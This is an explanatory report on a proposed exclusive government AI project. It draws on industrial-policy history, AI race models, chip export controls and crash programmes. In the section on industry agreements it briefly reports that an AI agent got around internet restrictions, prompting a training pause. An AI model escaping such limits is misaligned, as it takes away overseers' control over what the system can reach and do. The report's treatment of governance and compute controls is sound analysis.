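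Rodrik thinks the two governments had overcome a coordination failure. Their countries had well-educated workers but little machinery, so modern industry could be profitable, but each firm needed suppliers and specialised skills that did not yet exist locally. In Taiwan, for example, the government supervised construction of the first plastics plant and handed it to a private entrepreneur in 1957. By 1966 four private firms were making the same plastic from an imported material. They could get a cheaper material from a chemical that the state oil company produced, so the government forced them into a joint venture with that company and another state firm.

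The Korean government guaranteed the industrial group Hyundai's foreign borrowing for a new shipyard and supplied the financial guarantees that helped win its first order. When a slump in world shipping in 1975 led foreign customers to cancel their orders, President Park made Korean refineries ship their oil in Korean-owned tankers. So this guarantee did have a cost, at least part of which fell on the refineries. Hyundai also needed protection from the world market, whereas the only danger in the two-firm game is that the other firm fails to invest.

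The best evidence for Rodrik's account is that investment became more profitable as it increased. The real return on capital in Korean manufacturing rose from 9–18 per cent in the mid-to-late 1950s to 16–38 per cent between 1967 and 1972. More investment would normally push returns down, so this suggests that the new industries were making one another more profitable. But the Korean and Taiwanese governments had also removed policies that discouraged investment, which could have raised returns too. Rodrik calls the evidence for a coordination failure "necessarily circumstantial". Cheap credit in Korea and tax breaks in Taiwan also make it harder to tell how much coordination alone achieved.

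Both countries grew mainly by accumulating capital. Their productivity growth was respectable but no better than that of several Latin American countries. Ships and plastics were catch-up industries, whose products and methods already existed abroad, so officials knew what they were aiming for. Rosenstein-Rodan also expected his plan to use existing technical knowledge. The Asian record is good evidence that governments can get factories built when the technology already exists, but much weaker evidence that they can direct invention.

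Private firms can sometimes coordinate investment themselves. In the classical picture, planners make sure that investors take account of benefits to other businesses. Morck (2011) argues in *Finance and Governance in Developing Economies* that a large business group may succeed where planners fail, because its controlling owner gains when its businesses help one another. Google's ownership of its data centres and Amazon's stake in Anthropic already work somewhat like this.

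### Why restraint is harder to arrange

In a simple model, two AI developers can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 5, and if both rush, each gets 3. If only one rushes, it gets 6 and the other gets 1. Each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, since it gets 6 instead of 5 against a careful rival and 3 instead of 1 against one that rushes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers rush even though both would prefer the careful outcome.

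Promising compensation works badly here. To make a developer careful whatever its rival does, the government would have to pay it more than 2, and would owe this to both developers whenever the policy worked. A fine of more than 2 for rushing would be cheaper, since developers who expected it would be careful and never pay. But they will expect it only if somebody can detect rushing, and inspectors must keep looking even when they find nothing. Voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, don't change the payoffs unless a company loses something by breaking them.

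Developers may keep a truce if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each threatens to rush in every later round if the other rushes once. A developer that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in each later round. If each sees at least a one-in-three chance of another round, the truce can hold without a government. This requires the developers to see what their rivals are doing. It also fails if one of them thinks the next model will settle the competition for good, because that developer expects no later rounds in which to lose anything.

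### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a final round, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

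Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

se ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It also falls when μ is small, because then cutting corners matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

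| Capabilities each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These figures illustrate the model rather than forecast the risk, since nobody has measured μ or e. They support merging developers, as long as the merger does not make the remaining rivals more hostile. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 merged into two national projects with an enmity of 1, and all teams knew each other's capability, the risk would fall only from 45 to 42 per cent. In some cases where teams know only their own capability, a merger can even raise the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

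In the model, knowing more about capabilities also usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This result does not apply to sharing safety methods, which the model leaves out.

When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team could overtake only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good for the second team when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's chance of success is 30 per cent when enmity is 1 and 60 per cent when enmity is 0.5. Aschenbrenner and MacAskill likewise expect a project with a large lead to be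 able to slow down.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a real leader would use its advantage this way. A government might not value safety enough to use its lead for it, and a rival that expected to lose might attack first. The model excludes both possibilities because it assumes that every team fears disaster and none can attack another. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything and that more safety always means less speed. In practice, developers release a series of models and can learn from accidents with the early ones, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell.

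Rendall and colleagues also question whether the United States and China are in a race. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but their argument does not depend on China staying out of the race. They fear that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel forced to compete if Americans insist that it already is.

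Such a race would depend on expectations, so it would resemble the investment game more than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose rushing alone brings 4 instead of 6, because the developer knows it may lose control of what it builds. Being careful against a careful rival now pays better, at 5, so if both are careful, neither wants to change. They can still both end up rushing, because being careful against a rival that rushes brings only 1. A developer will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Governments could then help a great deal by providing credible information about what each side is doing.

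The payoff from rushing alone therefore determines which remedy would work. Developers who expect winning to be worth the danger must face penalties as well as inspections. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. If officials would reason this way, reassuring them that rivals are holding back will not be enough.

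### Wasteful duplication

Another argument for central control is that competing developers pay for the same work several times. The British economist G. B. Richardson made a general version of this argument in *Information and Investment* (1960). When everyone can see an opportunity, a firm cannot tell whether to take it without knowing how many others will. Suppose buyers will pay 30 in total for the output of some new plants, and each plant costs 10. Two builders would each gain 5 and three would break even, but four would each lose 2.5. Unlike shoe factories and railways, these investments reduce one another's returns, so the government would have to limit building, as Japan did with industrial capacity. Companies also have a reason to favor such limits, because less competition lets them charge more.

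In AI, the duplicated work is mostly research. Several companies train similar models, and since final training runs use less than half of research computing, repeated experiments probably waste more than repeated final runs. Secrecy adds to the waste because companies repeat failures that their rivals have hidden. A single project could keep one record of failed experiments and use the savings to run new ones.

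But nobody knows in advance which experiments will be wasteful. If a method has a 30 per cent chance of working, five teams trying different methods have an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, provided their chances are independent. If all five try the same method, the chance is still only 30 per cent. Rival teams therefore produce information when they disagree about what will work. A centralised project could pay for five internal teams, but the same managers would choose all five methods and might reject an unfashionable one that works. Duplication is a stronger argument for sharing results and standard equipment than for putting all research under one management.

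### Which problem AI has

Frontier developers have been increasing their spending on compute several-fold a year without a government guarantee, which is evidence against a general coordination failure. In the classical case, investors hold back because nobody else is investing, whereas AI developers invest more when they see rivals investing. They may still be spending the wrong amount, since a race can cause overinvestment, but a big push for frontier training in the United States would address a shortage that does not appear to exist.

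Some inputs are closer to the classical case. A power company may hesitate to build for a data centre that might never open, and the data centre's owner cannot start without power. Murphy and colleagues point out that one large customer can solve this problem, as coffee growers did for railways in Colombia in the 1880s. An AI company can do the same by signing a long electricity contract. A government guarantee is more useful where no customer is large enough, or where the power station will last much longer than any contract an AI company will sign.

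Chip factories also need committed customers before they are built. Anthropic's long contracts for future chips already provide some of that commitment. Belfield's allied partnership would add a government promise to buy the next generation of chips. The promise might cost little if private demand stayed high, because the government could resell chips it did not need. If demand collapsed, it would be expensive, much like Hyundai's guarantee in 1975.

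Security resembles the investment game in that each company's precautions are worth more when the others take them too. If several companies have similar models, a spy needs to rob only the least protected one. Companies have a private reason to guard their secrets, but it does not account for the harm to everyone else if a dangerous model is stolen. Common standards would improve security at the weakest company, while protection against foreign intelligence services might require public money.

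Safety research is more like the worker training that Rosenstein-Rodan described. A company that discovers and publishes a better way to control AI pays the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, so it may do too little research even when it knows others are doing some. Grants or shared laboratories could correct that, but a promise will not. Rendall and colleagues think collaborative safety research might succeed even if other cooperation fails. Racing would still be a problem, because a developer in a hurry can ignore a safety method even when it is free.

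A guarantee for AI developers might help where Rodrik's conditions for a serious coordination failure hold. One condition is large economies of scale, which frontier training has. Another is that an industry must find some of its inputs locally. Frontier training partly meets this condition, since power and experienced research teams are hard to import, but companies can rent computing from abroad. The last condition is that a country has a skilled workforce but little capital. The United States does not meet it because it has plenty of both. Britain, Canada and Germany, which have good researchers but no frontier developer, come closer. However, their businesses can already buy American models over the internet, so a new developer might not find enough customers even if its investment were guaranteed. A government that promised to cover the developer's losses would therefore be much more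 likely to have to pay than the government in the two-firm game.

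## Stopping training outside the project

An exclusive project has to stop other companies from training frontier models, even when they have the money, staff and desire to do so. The closest precedent is Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to limit how many firms entered growing industries and how much each built. Its officials thought Japanese firms had to be large to survive against American and European ones, and that "excessive competition" at home was keeping them small.

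### What MITI could withhold

Control over foreign currency was the ministry's strongest tool. Japan was short of dollars, and a firm that wanted to import a commodity had to apply to MITI for the currency to pay for it. By setting the currency budget for each commodity, the ministry in effect set an import quota. It could also use currency as a reward, and gave more to oil companies that supplied more naphtha, the petrochemical industry's raw material, according to *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021).

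Firms also needed approval to license foreign technology or take a foreign partner. In 1962 the government refused to let Mitsubishi learn from Fiat how to build passenger cars. MITI used similar powers to bargain with foreign companies. In 1960 IBM got permission to send home the profits of its Japanese subsidiary. In return, it licensed its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers and delayed its own production in Japan for two years.

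MITI's third tool was "administrative guidance", advice without legal force. Firms followed it when it suited them or when they feared MITI would use its other powers against them.

Historians disagree about how much this achieved, and they often cite the same dispute from 1965. Demand for steel fell that year, and MITI asked the steelmakers to cut production. Sumitomo Metals refused its quota. On 19 November the vice-minister announced that MITI would limit the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. In the usual account, Sumitomo gave in. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, argue that Sumitomo won and that historians mistook MITI's face-saving press releases for the outcome. They cite two earlier scholars who also dissented, one writing that Sumitomo went ahead with its expansion and the other that it made MITI withdraw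 the threat and raise Sumitomo's share of production. Even in a leading version of the usual account, Sumitomo won a small concession on its next quota and the cartel ended within a year.

Miwa and Ramseyer claim that Japanese politicians withheld the powers MITI would have needed to steer industry. This fits what happened in the car industry. They also make the broader claim that the government never tried to steer industry, because voters did not want it to, but MITI plainly did try.

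### The plan to merge the carmakers

Toyota and Nissan made 83 per cent of Japan's passenger cars in 1950. By 1960 newcomers had reduced their share to 59 per cent, and Japan was preparing to open its market to imports. Toyota's *Section 2. Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital* describes a plan that MITI drew up in May 1961 to divide the manufacturers into three groups. One group would mass-produce ordinary cars, another would make specialised models such as sports cars, and the third minicars. The first group would probably have contained only Toyota and Nissan. The law that MITI drafted to carry out the plan would have required a company to get permission before it started making a new kind of car.

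The presidents of the car companies sat on the committee that considered the plan, and in December 1962 they endorsed its principles. They backed away a few weeks later, when MITI turned to specific measures, because no company would agree to be the one to give up. Even Toyota and Nissan, which had the most to gain, stayed neutral because they disliked the amount of government involvement.

Honda was then the largest motorcycle maker and did not yet sell cars, so the plan would have kept it out of the car market. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, told reporters that he wanted free competition, and his company hurried to enter the market before the plan took effect. It showed a prototype sports car in October 1962 and put its first car on sale a year later, before testing it fully, then had to withdraw and redesign it. An AI developer that expected a ban on large training runs would have the same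 reason to start one early and test less.

MITI meanwhile asked parliament, in a bill of March 1963, for legal power to allow mergers and joint investment that the law against monopolies otherwise forbade. The bill covered cars, special steels, petrochemicals and several other industries. The Fair Trade Commission, which enforced that law, and the main business federation opposed the bill. So did the banks, which did not want officials interfering with their client firms. The government introduced the bill three times, and each time parliament let it lapse.

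The ministry fell back on persuasion and cheap loans. Its merger loans came to only 11.9 billion yen ($33 million), too little to change a large carmaker's plans. Nissan did take over Prince in 1966, but mainly because Prince was in financial trouble. According to Toyota, the Fair Trade Commission approved the merger because the combined firm would still be smaller than Toyota. That reasoning left Toyota, the market leader, unable to merge with anyone. MITI also supported a merger of Mitsubishi with Isuzu and Fuji Heavy Industries, but both smaller firms feared that Mitsubishi would absorb them, and the talks collapsed.

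Japan still had eleven makers of passenger cars in 1965, and two years later it overtook West Germany to become the world's second-largest car-producing country. Competition at home wasn't the only cause, since the government kept out imported cars until 1965 and foreign investors for longer. But the newcomers pushed the established firms to innovate, and MITI's plan would have excluded one of the best of them. A government that closes frontier AI training to everyone outside its project also risks excluding one of the best developers, and it will never find out what the excluded companies would have built.

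### Limits that encouraged building

MITI also tried to restrain investment by firms that were already in an industry. Hatase and Matsubayashi (2016), in *Does government promote or hinder capital accumulation?*, matched records of these interventions with the half-yearly accounts of firms in steel, chemicals, textiles and paper from 1964 to 1972. For each group of firms they estimated

investment rate = a + b × profit rate + c × policy

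where "policy" is 1 in a half-year when the government acted and 0 otherwise. If a curb works, c is negative. Among the seven steelmakers with blast furnaces, curbs had no measurable effect in the same half-year or the next one, and a year later they went with higher investment. In textiles, they reduced investment at first and raised it later. In organic chemicals, they reduced it for a single half-year. Seven firms are a small sample, and investment was rising so fast in those years that the trend could hide a modest effect. Still, there is little here to suggest that the curbs achieved much.

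The perverse results appeared where the government based its limits on firms' existing shares of production or capacity. Suppose two steelmakers each have capacity for 60 units, and the ministry lets the industry produce 100, divided in proportion to capacity, so each may make 50. If one firm expands to 80, its allowance rises to 57 and its rival's falls to 43. The rival then expands to 80 as well, and both are back at 50, but the industry now has capacity for 160 units instead of 120. If a government rationed AI training according to the chips each company already owned, companies would have the same reason to hoard chips.

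In petrochemicals, MITI tried to keep newcomers out by making entry expensive. A new plant for ethylene, the industry's basic material, had to produce at least 40,000 tons a year in 1960, 100,000 tons in 1965 and 300,000 tons in 1967. The established firms supported the last increase because they expected it to deter competitors. But three new groups won approval for plants of the required size, and five existing producers built second ones. The rule set a minimum size for new plants but didn't limit their number. Shimamoto also blames far too optimistic demand forecasts. In the 1970s demand fell, and the industry had to form cartels and scrap plants.

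One company, Tonen, got round the rule in a way that an AI developer could copy. The regulations covered the early stages of production, so Tonen planned small facilities for those stages and very large ones for the later stages. It then asked MITI to let it correct the imbalance, and added the early-stage capacity it had wanted from the start. Under a limit on pre-training alone, a developer could build a huge data centre for later training, then argue that leaving its chips idle was wasteful and that it should be allowed to use them for pre-training.

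Governments have had more success in closing plants, though the totals can overstate it. When MITI organised cuts in the cement industry in 1985, it aimed to remove 30 million of the industry's 129 million tons of capacity, but 25 million of those 30 million tons were already idle. China closed a lot of steel capacity in the late 2010s, including illegal mills, but *Policies to Reduce Excess Capacity in the Chinese Iron and Steel Industry* (Kawabata and Yin, 2020) found that capacity kept growing where officials were not monitoring it, which offset part of the reduction.

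### Chips and the Defense Production Act

AI developers depend on advanced chips as Japanese steelmakers depended on foreign currency. A US president might be able to take control of these chips under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could declare the project's contracts necessary for national defence, oblige companies to accept them, and then use the Act's power over the distribution of essential supplies to direct chips and computing services to the project. If the project took nearly all of them, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run, even though no law would forbid it and the companies would remain private.

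On a literal reading the Act appears to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. One difficulty is that the Act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A project that needed a tenth of the country's chips would struggle to justify taking the rest, since the real purpose would be to deny them to others.

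Courts may also block a government that acts without clear legal authority. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A new statute on AI training would remove much of the doubt, but a legislature may refuse to pass one, as MITI's failed bill shows. Congress also has to renew most of the Defense Production Act's powers every few years.

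Even full control over chip sales would leave companies with the chips they already own. At the speed assumed earlier for a 10^26 FLOP run, a developer with a million H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 46 days. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because developers must keep buying new generations to remain competitive. That is a good argument about a commercial race, but old chips keep working, and a developer that could not buy new ones might still reach a dangerous level of capability, just later than its rivals. To prevent this, the government would have to take over the developer's data centres or monitor how they were used.

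### Reaching developers abroad

The Defense Production Act gives the president no direct power over a developer in China. The main lever there is export controls on advanced chips, which the United States introduced in October 2022 and several allies later joined. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that the US government has repeatedly loosened these controls.

Belfield would build on these controls with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries whose rules for frontier training met international standards. He expects it to develop in four phases:

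1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with.
2. Each holder is responsible for a chip until it passes the chip on, and inspectors check random samples.
3. Manufacturers build in features that reveal a chip's location or restrict its use.
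4. Members stop selling the chips to countries that don't take part.

Random checks could work because frontier training runs need so many chips. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million chips in a registry, or 1 per cent, have disappeared. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99^300).

To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would reply a few microseconds late. The delay would in fact be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method more practical than he suggests.

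A chip can be used in a forbidden training run even if it is where it is supposed to be. Manufacturers could therefore limit how fast chips exchange data, so that buyers could run finished models on them but could not easily combine them into a large training cluster. They could also make each chip slow down or stop unless its permission to operate was regularly renewed.

The chip supply chain is unusually well suited to such controls. Many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by a single company, whereas each of the goods on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a top AI chip, so the rules would affect little else.

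Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage chip smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and efforts to build chips outside the members' control. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might also resent the hierarchy. In 2024 he thought smuggling was minor and an independent supply of chips was years away.

Under this agreement, any country that met the standards could let its companies train frontier models, so a project would not be exclusive. Members could also require chip buyers to leave frontier training to the project, but buyers would then be giving up much more for the same chips.

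### Paying countries to stop

Another approach is to make stopping profitable. Forethought's draft treaty would give countries that obey its ban the profits from 10 per cent of the project's shares. It divides half of these shares equally among the countries and half by population.

If the project earned $500 billion a year and 180 countries qualified, each would receive about $140 million from the equal half. A country with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive another $250 million. For a country that was never going to train a frontier model, this would be free money. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would get roughly $4.5 billion, which is very little in return for giving up frontier AI. Anthropic alone spent about twice that on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026.

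So the project would have to rely mainly on the threat to cut other countries out of AI-related trade. The strength of that threat would depend on how much better the project's products were than anything China could make for itself. Countries would also need to trust the project's judgement. Its members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries qualified, and a country that had stopped training might worry about losing its reward over an unrelated dispute.

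### How a compute limit decays

All these measures depend on knowing which training runs to stop, and most proposals use a limit on compute. Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

With a threefold improvement each year, training that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. At the chip prices used earlier, the cost falls from $220 million to about $24 million, even if chips get no cheaper.

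Threefold a year is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The range makes a large difference to how long a limit lasts. The last column of this table shows when outsiders could match a model that the project trained with 10^28 FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit, while staying within the limit themselves.

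| Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain in efficiency | What took 10^26 FLOP takes, after two years | Time until outsiders can match the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 47 months |

Outsiders may improve more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the gains are much larger in big training runs than in small ones. The project would also keep its methods secret, and outsiders who could not run large experiments would discover fewer of their own. But outsiders could also improve faster, because the 2012 to 2023 estimates mostly predate the practice of training models to reason at length, which has made models more capable without a matching increase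 in pre-training.

To keep up with threefold yearly gains, the project would have to cut the draft treaty's limit from 10^27 to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP within four years. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 800,000 H100s for eight weeks, but a run at the lower limit would need only 10,000 for the same time. Inspectors who began by watching a few giant companies would end up watching many medium-sized data centres, including some that belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

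Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, could shorten the delay further. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. An Epoch analysis from October 2025 put the average lag at about three months. The two analyses use different measures, and good benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. But even a one-year lag would be shorter than any delay in the table. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a ban that covered only American companies would not stop them from publishing models that those companies could not legally train.

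### Agreements among the companies

Companies could also agree to slow down without waiting for a government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and agreed with him about pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Three days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

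The companies made firm commitments only to what each could do by itself. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume will also be its choice, while its competitors could keep training. The White House accord that followed covered internal controls and auditors, not the speed of development. The evaluators might still help make an agreement possible, since a truce in the racing game lasts only if each developer can see what the others are doing.

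Coordinating the pace could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. Executives can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If rival companies agreed not to train above 10^27 FLOP, they would be agreeing to hold back their next products. They could argue that a training run is not a sale and that a court should weigh the agreement's benefits before deciding whether it is legal.

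A public safety argument might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because it thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and must take that claim to Congress. European Union law expressly prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment, except those that benefit consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place.

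The companies have safer options. Each can slow down independently, and together they can ask the government for a rule that binds them all. US law also gives some antitrust relief to joint research, but that would not obviously protect an agreement to do less research. The Defense Production Act is more promising. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government sponsorship and supervision, and it gives companies that keep to those agreements a defence against antitrust claims.

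Legal protection would not make the agreement hold. The steel cartel of 1965 had MITI's full support, but Sumitomo defied it to grow faster than its quota allowed. A fast-growing AI developer would have the same reason to defy any limit that kept it behind the leader.

### An input that firms cannot replace

MITI had power over a firm only when the firm could not get what it needed elsewhere. Shipping companies could borrow cheaply from the state's development bank if they accepted government controls. In the mid-1950s one of them, Sanko Steamship, announced that it would take no more of these loans and raised its money privately. Between 1964 and 1973 its stock market value rose from 3.6 billion to 514 billion yen, and Miwa and Ramseyer report that it grew faster than any other firm in the industry. Imported coal was harder to replace than a loan, so MITI used it to put pressure on Sumitomo.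 But in 1964 Japan had taken on international obligations to stop rationing currency for trade, so the ministry was already losing its most effective means of controlling firms.

Industrial policy experience applies here only where a government controls an input that firms cannot replace. That condition holds for a newcomer that wants to train a frontier model, because only a few companies can make enough of the best chips, and all of them depend on the United States and its allies. It holds only in part for existing developers, which already have large stocks of chips, and for China, which is building its own chip industry. It does not hold for training methods or published weights, which anyone can copy. Better methods also reduce the number of chips an outsider needs, so even complete control over new chips would be enough for only a few years.

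## Paying for the project: money, chips and electricity

A government that has barred everyone else from frontier training still has to do the training itself. Advocates often cite American crash programmes, in which the government spent heavily for a few years to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all produced what they were meant to, at very different costs.

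### The Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to do military research. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, trace the atomic bomb to this agency. By May 1942 its researchers had five possible ways to make the explosive material. Three separated a rare form of uranium from the common one, and two turned uranium into plutonium. Nobody knew which would work on an industrial scale, and the military feared that even a short delay could be catastrophic if Germany was also building a bomb. The scientists in charge therefore proposed pilot plants for all five methods, two of which were dropped in 1943.

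The research cost far less than the factories. OSRD spent about $19 million on fission, through more than 100 contracts, before it handed the work to the army in May 1943. An early estimate of the project's cost for 1942 to 1944 was $148 million. The whole project had cost about $2.2 billion by 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). That is equivalent to $22 billion at 2008 prices, or roughly $33 billion today, as US prices have risen by about half since 2008.

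According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the government had spent $512 million on a gaseous diffusion plant, $478 million on an electromagnetic plant and $16 million on a thermal diffusion plant, which it added later. All three used rival methods of enriching uranium. The plutonium works cost another $390 million, and the four together made up about three-quarters of the project's spending. The uranium plants turned out to be more useful together than apart, and the army passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

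General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, recruited companies such as DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, and contractors ran the production sites. The Nuclear Museum writes that he also obtained AAA priority, the highest claim on scarce materials, but *General Priorities Program*, part of the project's official history, says the project could use AAA only for orders that justified it. Officials kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attention, and raised it in steps between 1942 and 1944. A secret AI project would have the same difficulty, because priority for an order of a million chips would be easy to notice.

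### Apollo

The Apollo programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $147 billion at today's prices. NASA's budget rose eightfold, from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, according to a draft of Kantor and Whalley's study *Moonshot* (2023). Contractors did most of the work, employing 376,700 people on NASA projects in 1965, compared with 34,300 at NASA itself. In April 1962 President Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority for materials.

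NASA used paper studies to compare several ways of reaching the moon, then chose one in 1962. Building two would have been very expensive because the Saturn V rockets alone cost $6.4 billion, a third of the programme's total. A second launch system of similar size might have added another third.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US health and defence departments began Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine and deliver the first by January 2021. They had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by congressional auditors. That was about 0.06 per cent of US national output that year.

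The programme backed six vaccines, two of each of three types. Companies started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still under way, in some cases with the government bearing the financial risk. By the end of January 2021, two vaccines with about 95 per cent efficacy in trials had emergency authorisation, and companies had released 63.7 million doses. This was far short of the 300 million target, but it came within a year of the first research.

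Pfizer paid to develop its own vaccine. The government ordered 100 million doses in advance for $1.95 billion, and would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed. An advance order like this suits a product that the buyer can describe precisely and test on delivery.

Officials also used the Defense Production Act, the law a president might use to direct AI chips, to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. One official compared the ratings to a place at the head of the line, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. But a rating moves one buyer ahead of others without increasing supply, and one vaccine factory still waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had normally shipped within a week. So the government also paid to expand production capacity. GAO's *Defense Production Act* counted 43 agreements for COVID-19 medical supplies, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies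 used priority ratings or paid to expand domestic production.

### When several routes are worth paying for

Suppose that any working method is worth V, that each method costs c to try, and that each has an independent chance p of success. An extra method matters only if all the others fail, so the nth is worth trying when

V × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) > c

Suppose each method costs $5 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of success. If success is worth $100 billion, a government should try six methods, because the sixth adds just over $5 billion in expected value and the seventh only $3.5 billion. If success is worth $20 billion, it should try only one. War and pandemics justify trying several methods at once because they make quick success so valuable. Without that urgency, a government can save money by trying one method at a time and stopping when one works.

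OSRD varied its approach by problem. Scientists already understood the basic physics of radar, so the agency concentrated the work in one large laboratory that improved the equipment step by step. For malaria it supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The army eventually used atabrine, a drug that had been on sale before the war, but the search produced chloroquine, which became a major treatment afterwards.

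Parallel routes can also discourage investors. The government wanted companies to build plants that grew penicillin from mould, while OSRD was paying for research into a synthetic version. Companies were reportedly slower to build because the synthetic drug might succeed. A state AI project could similarly discourage people from investing in private developers, whose models it might soon surpass.

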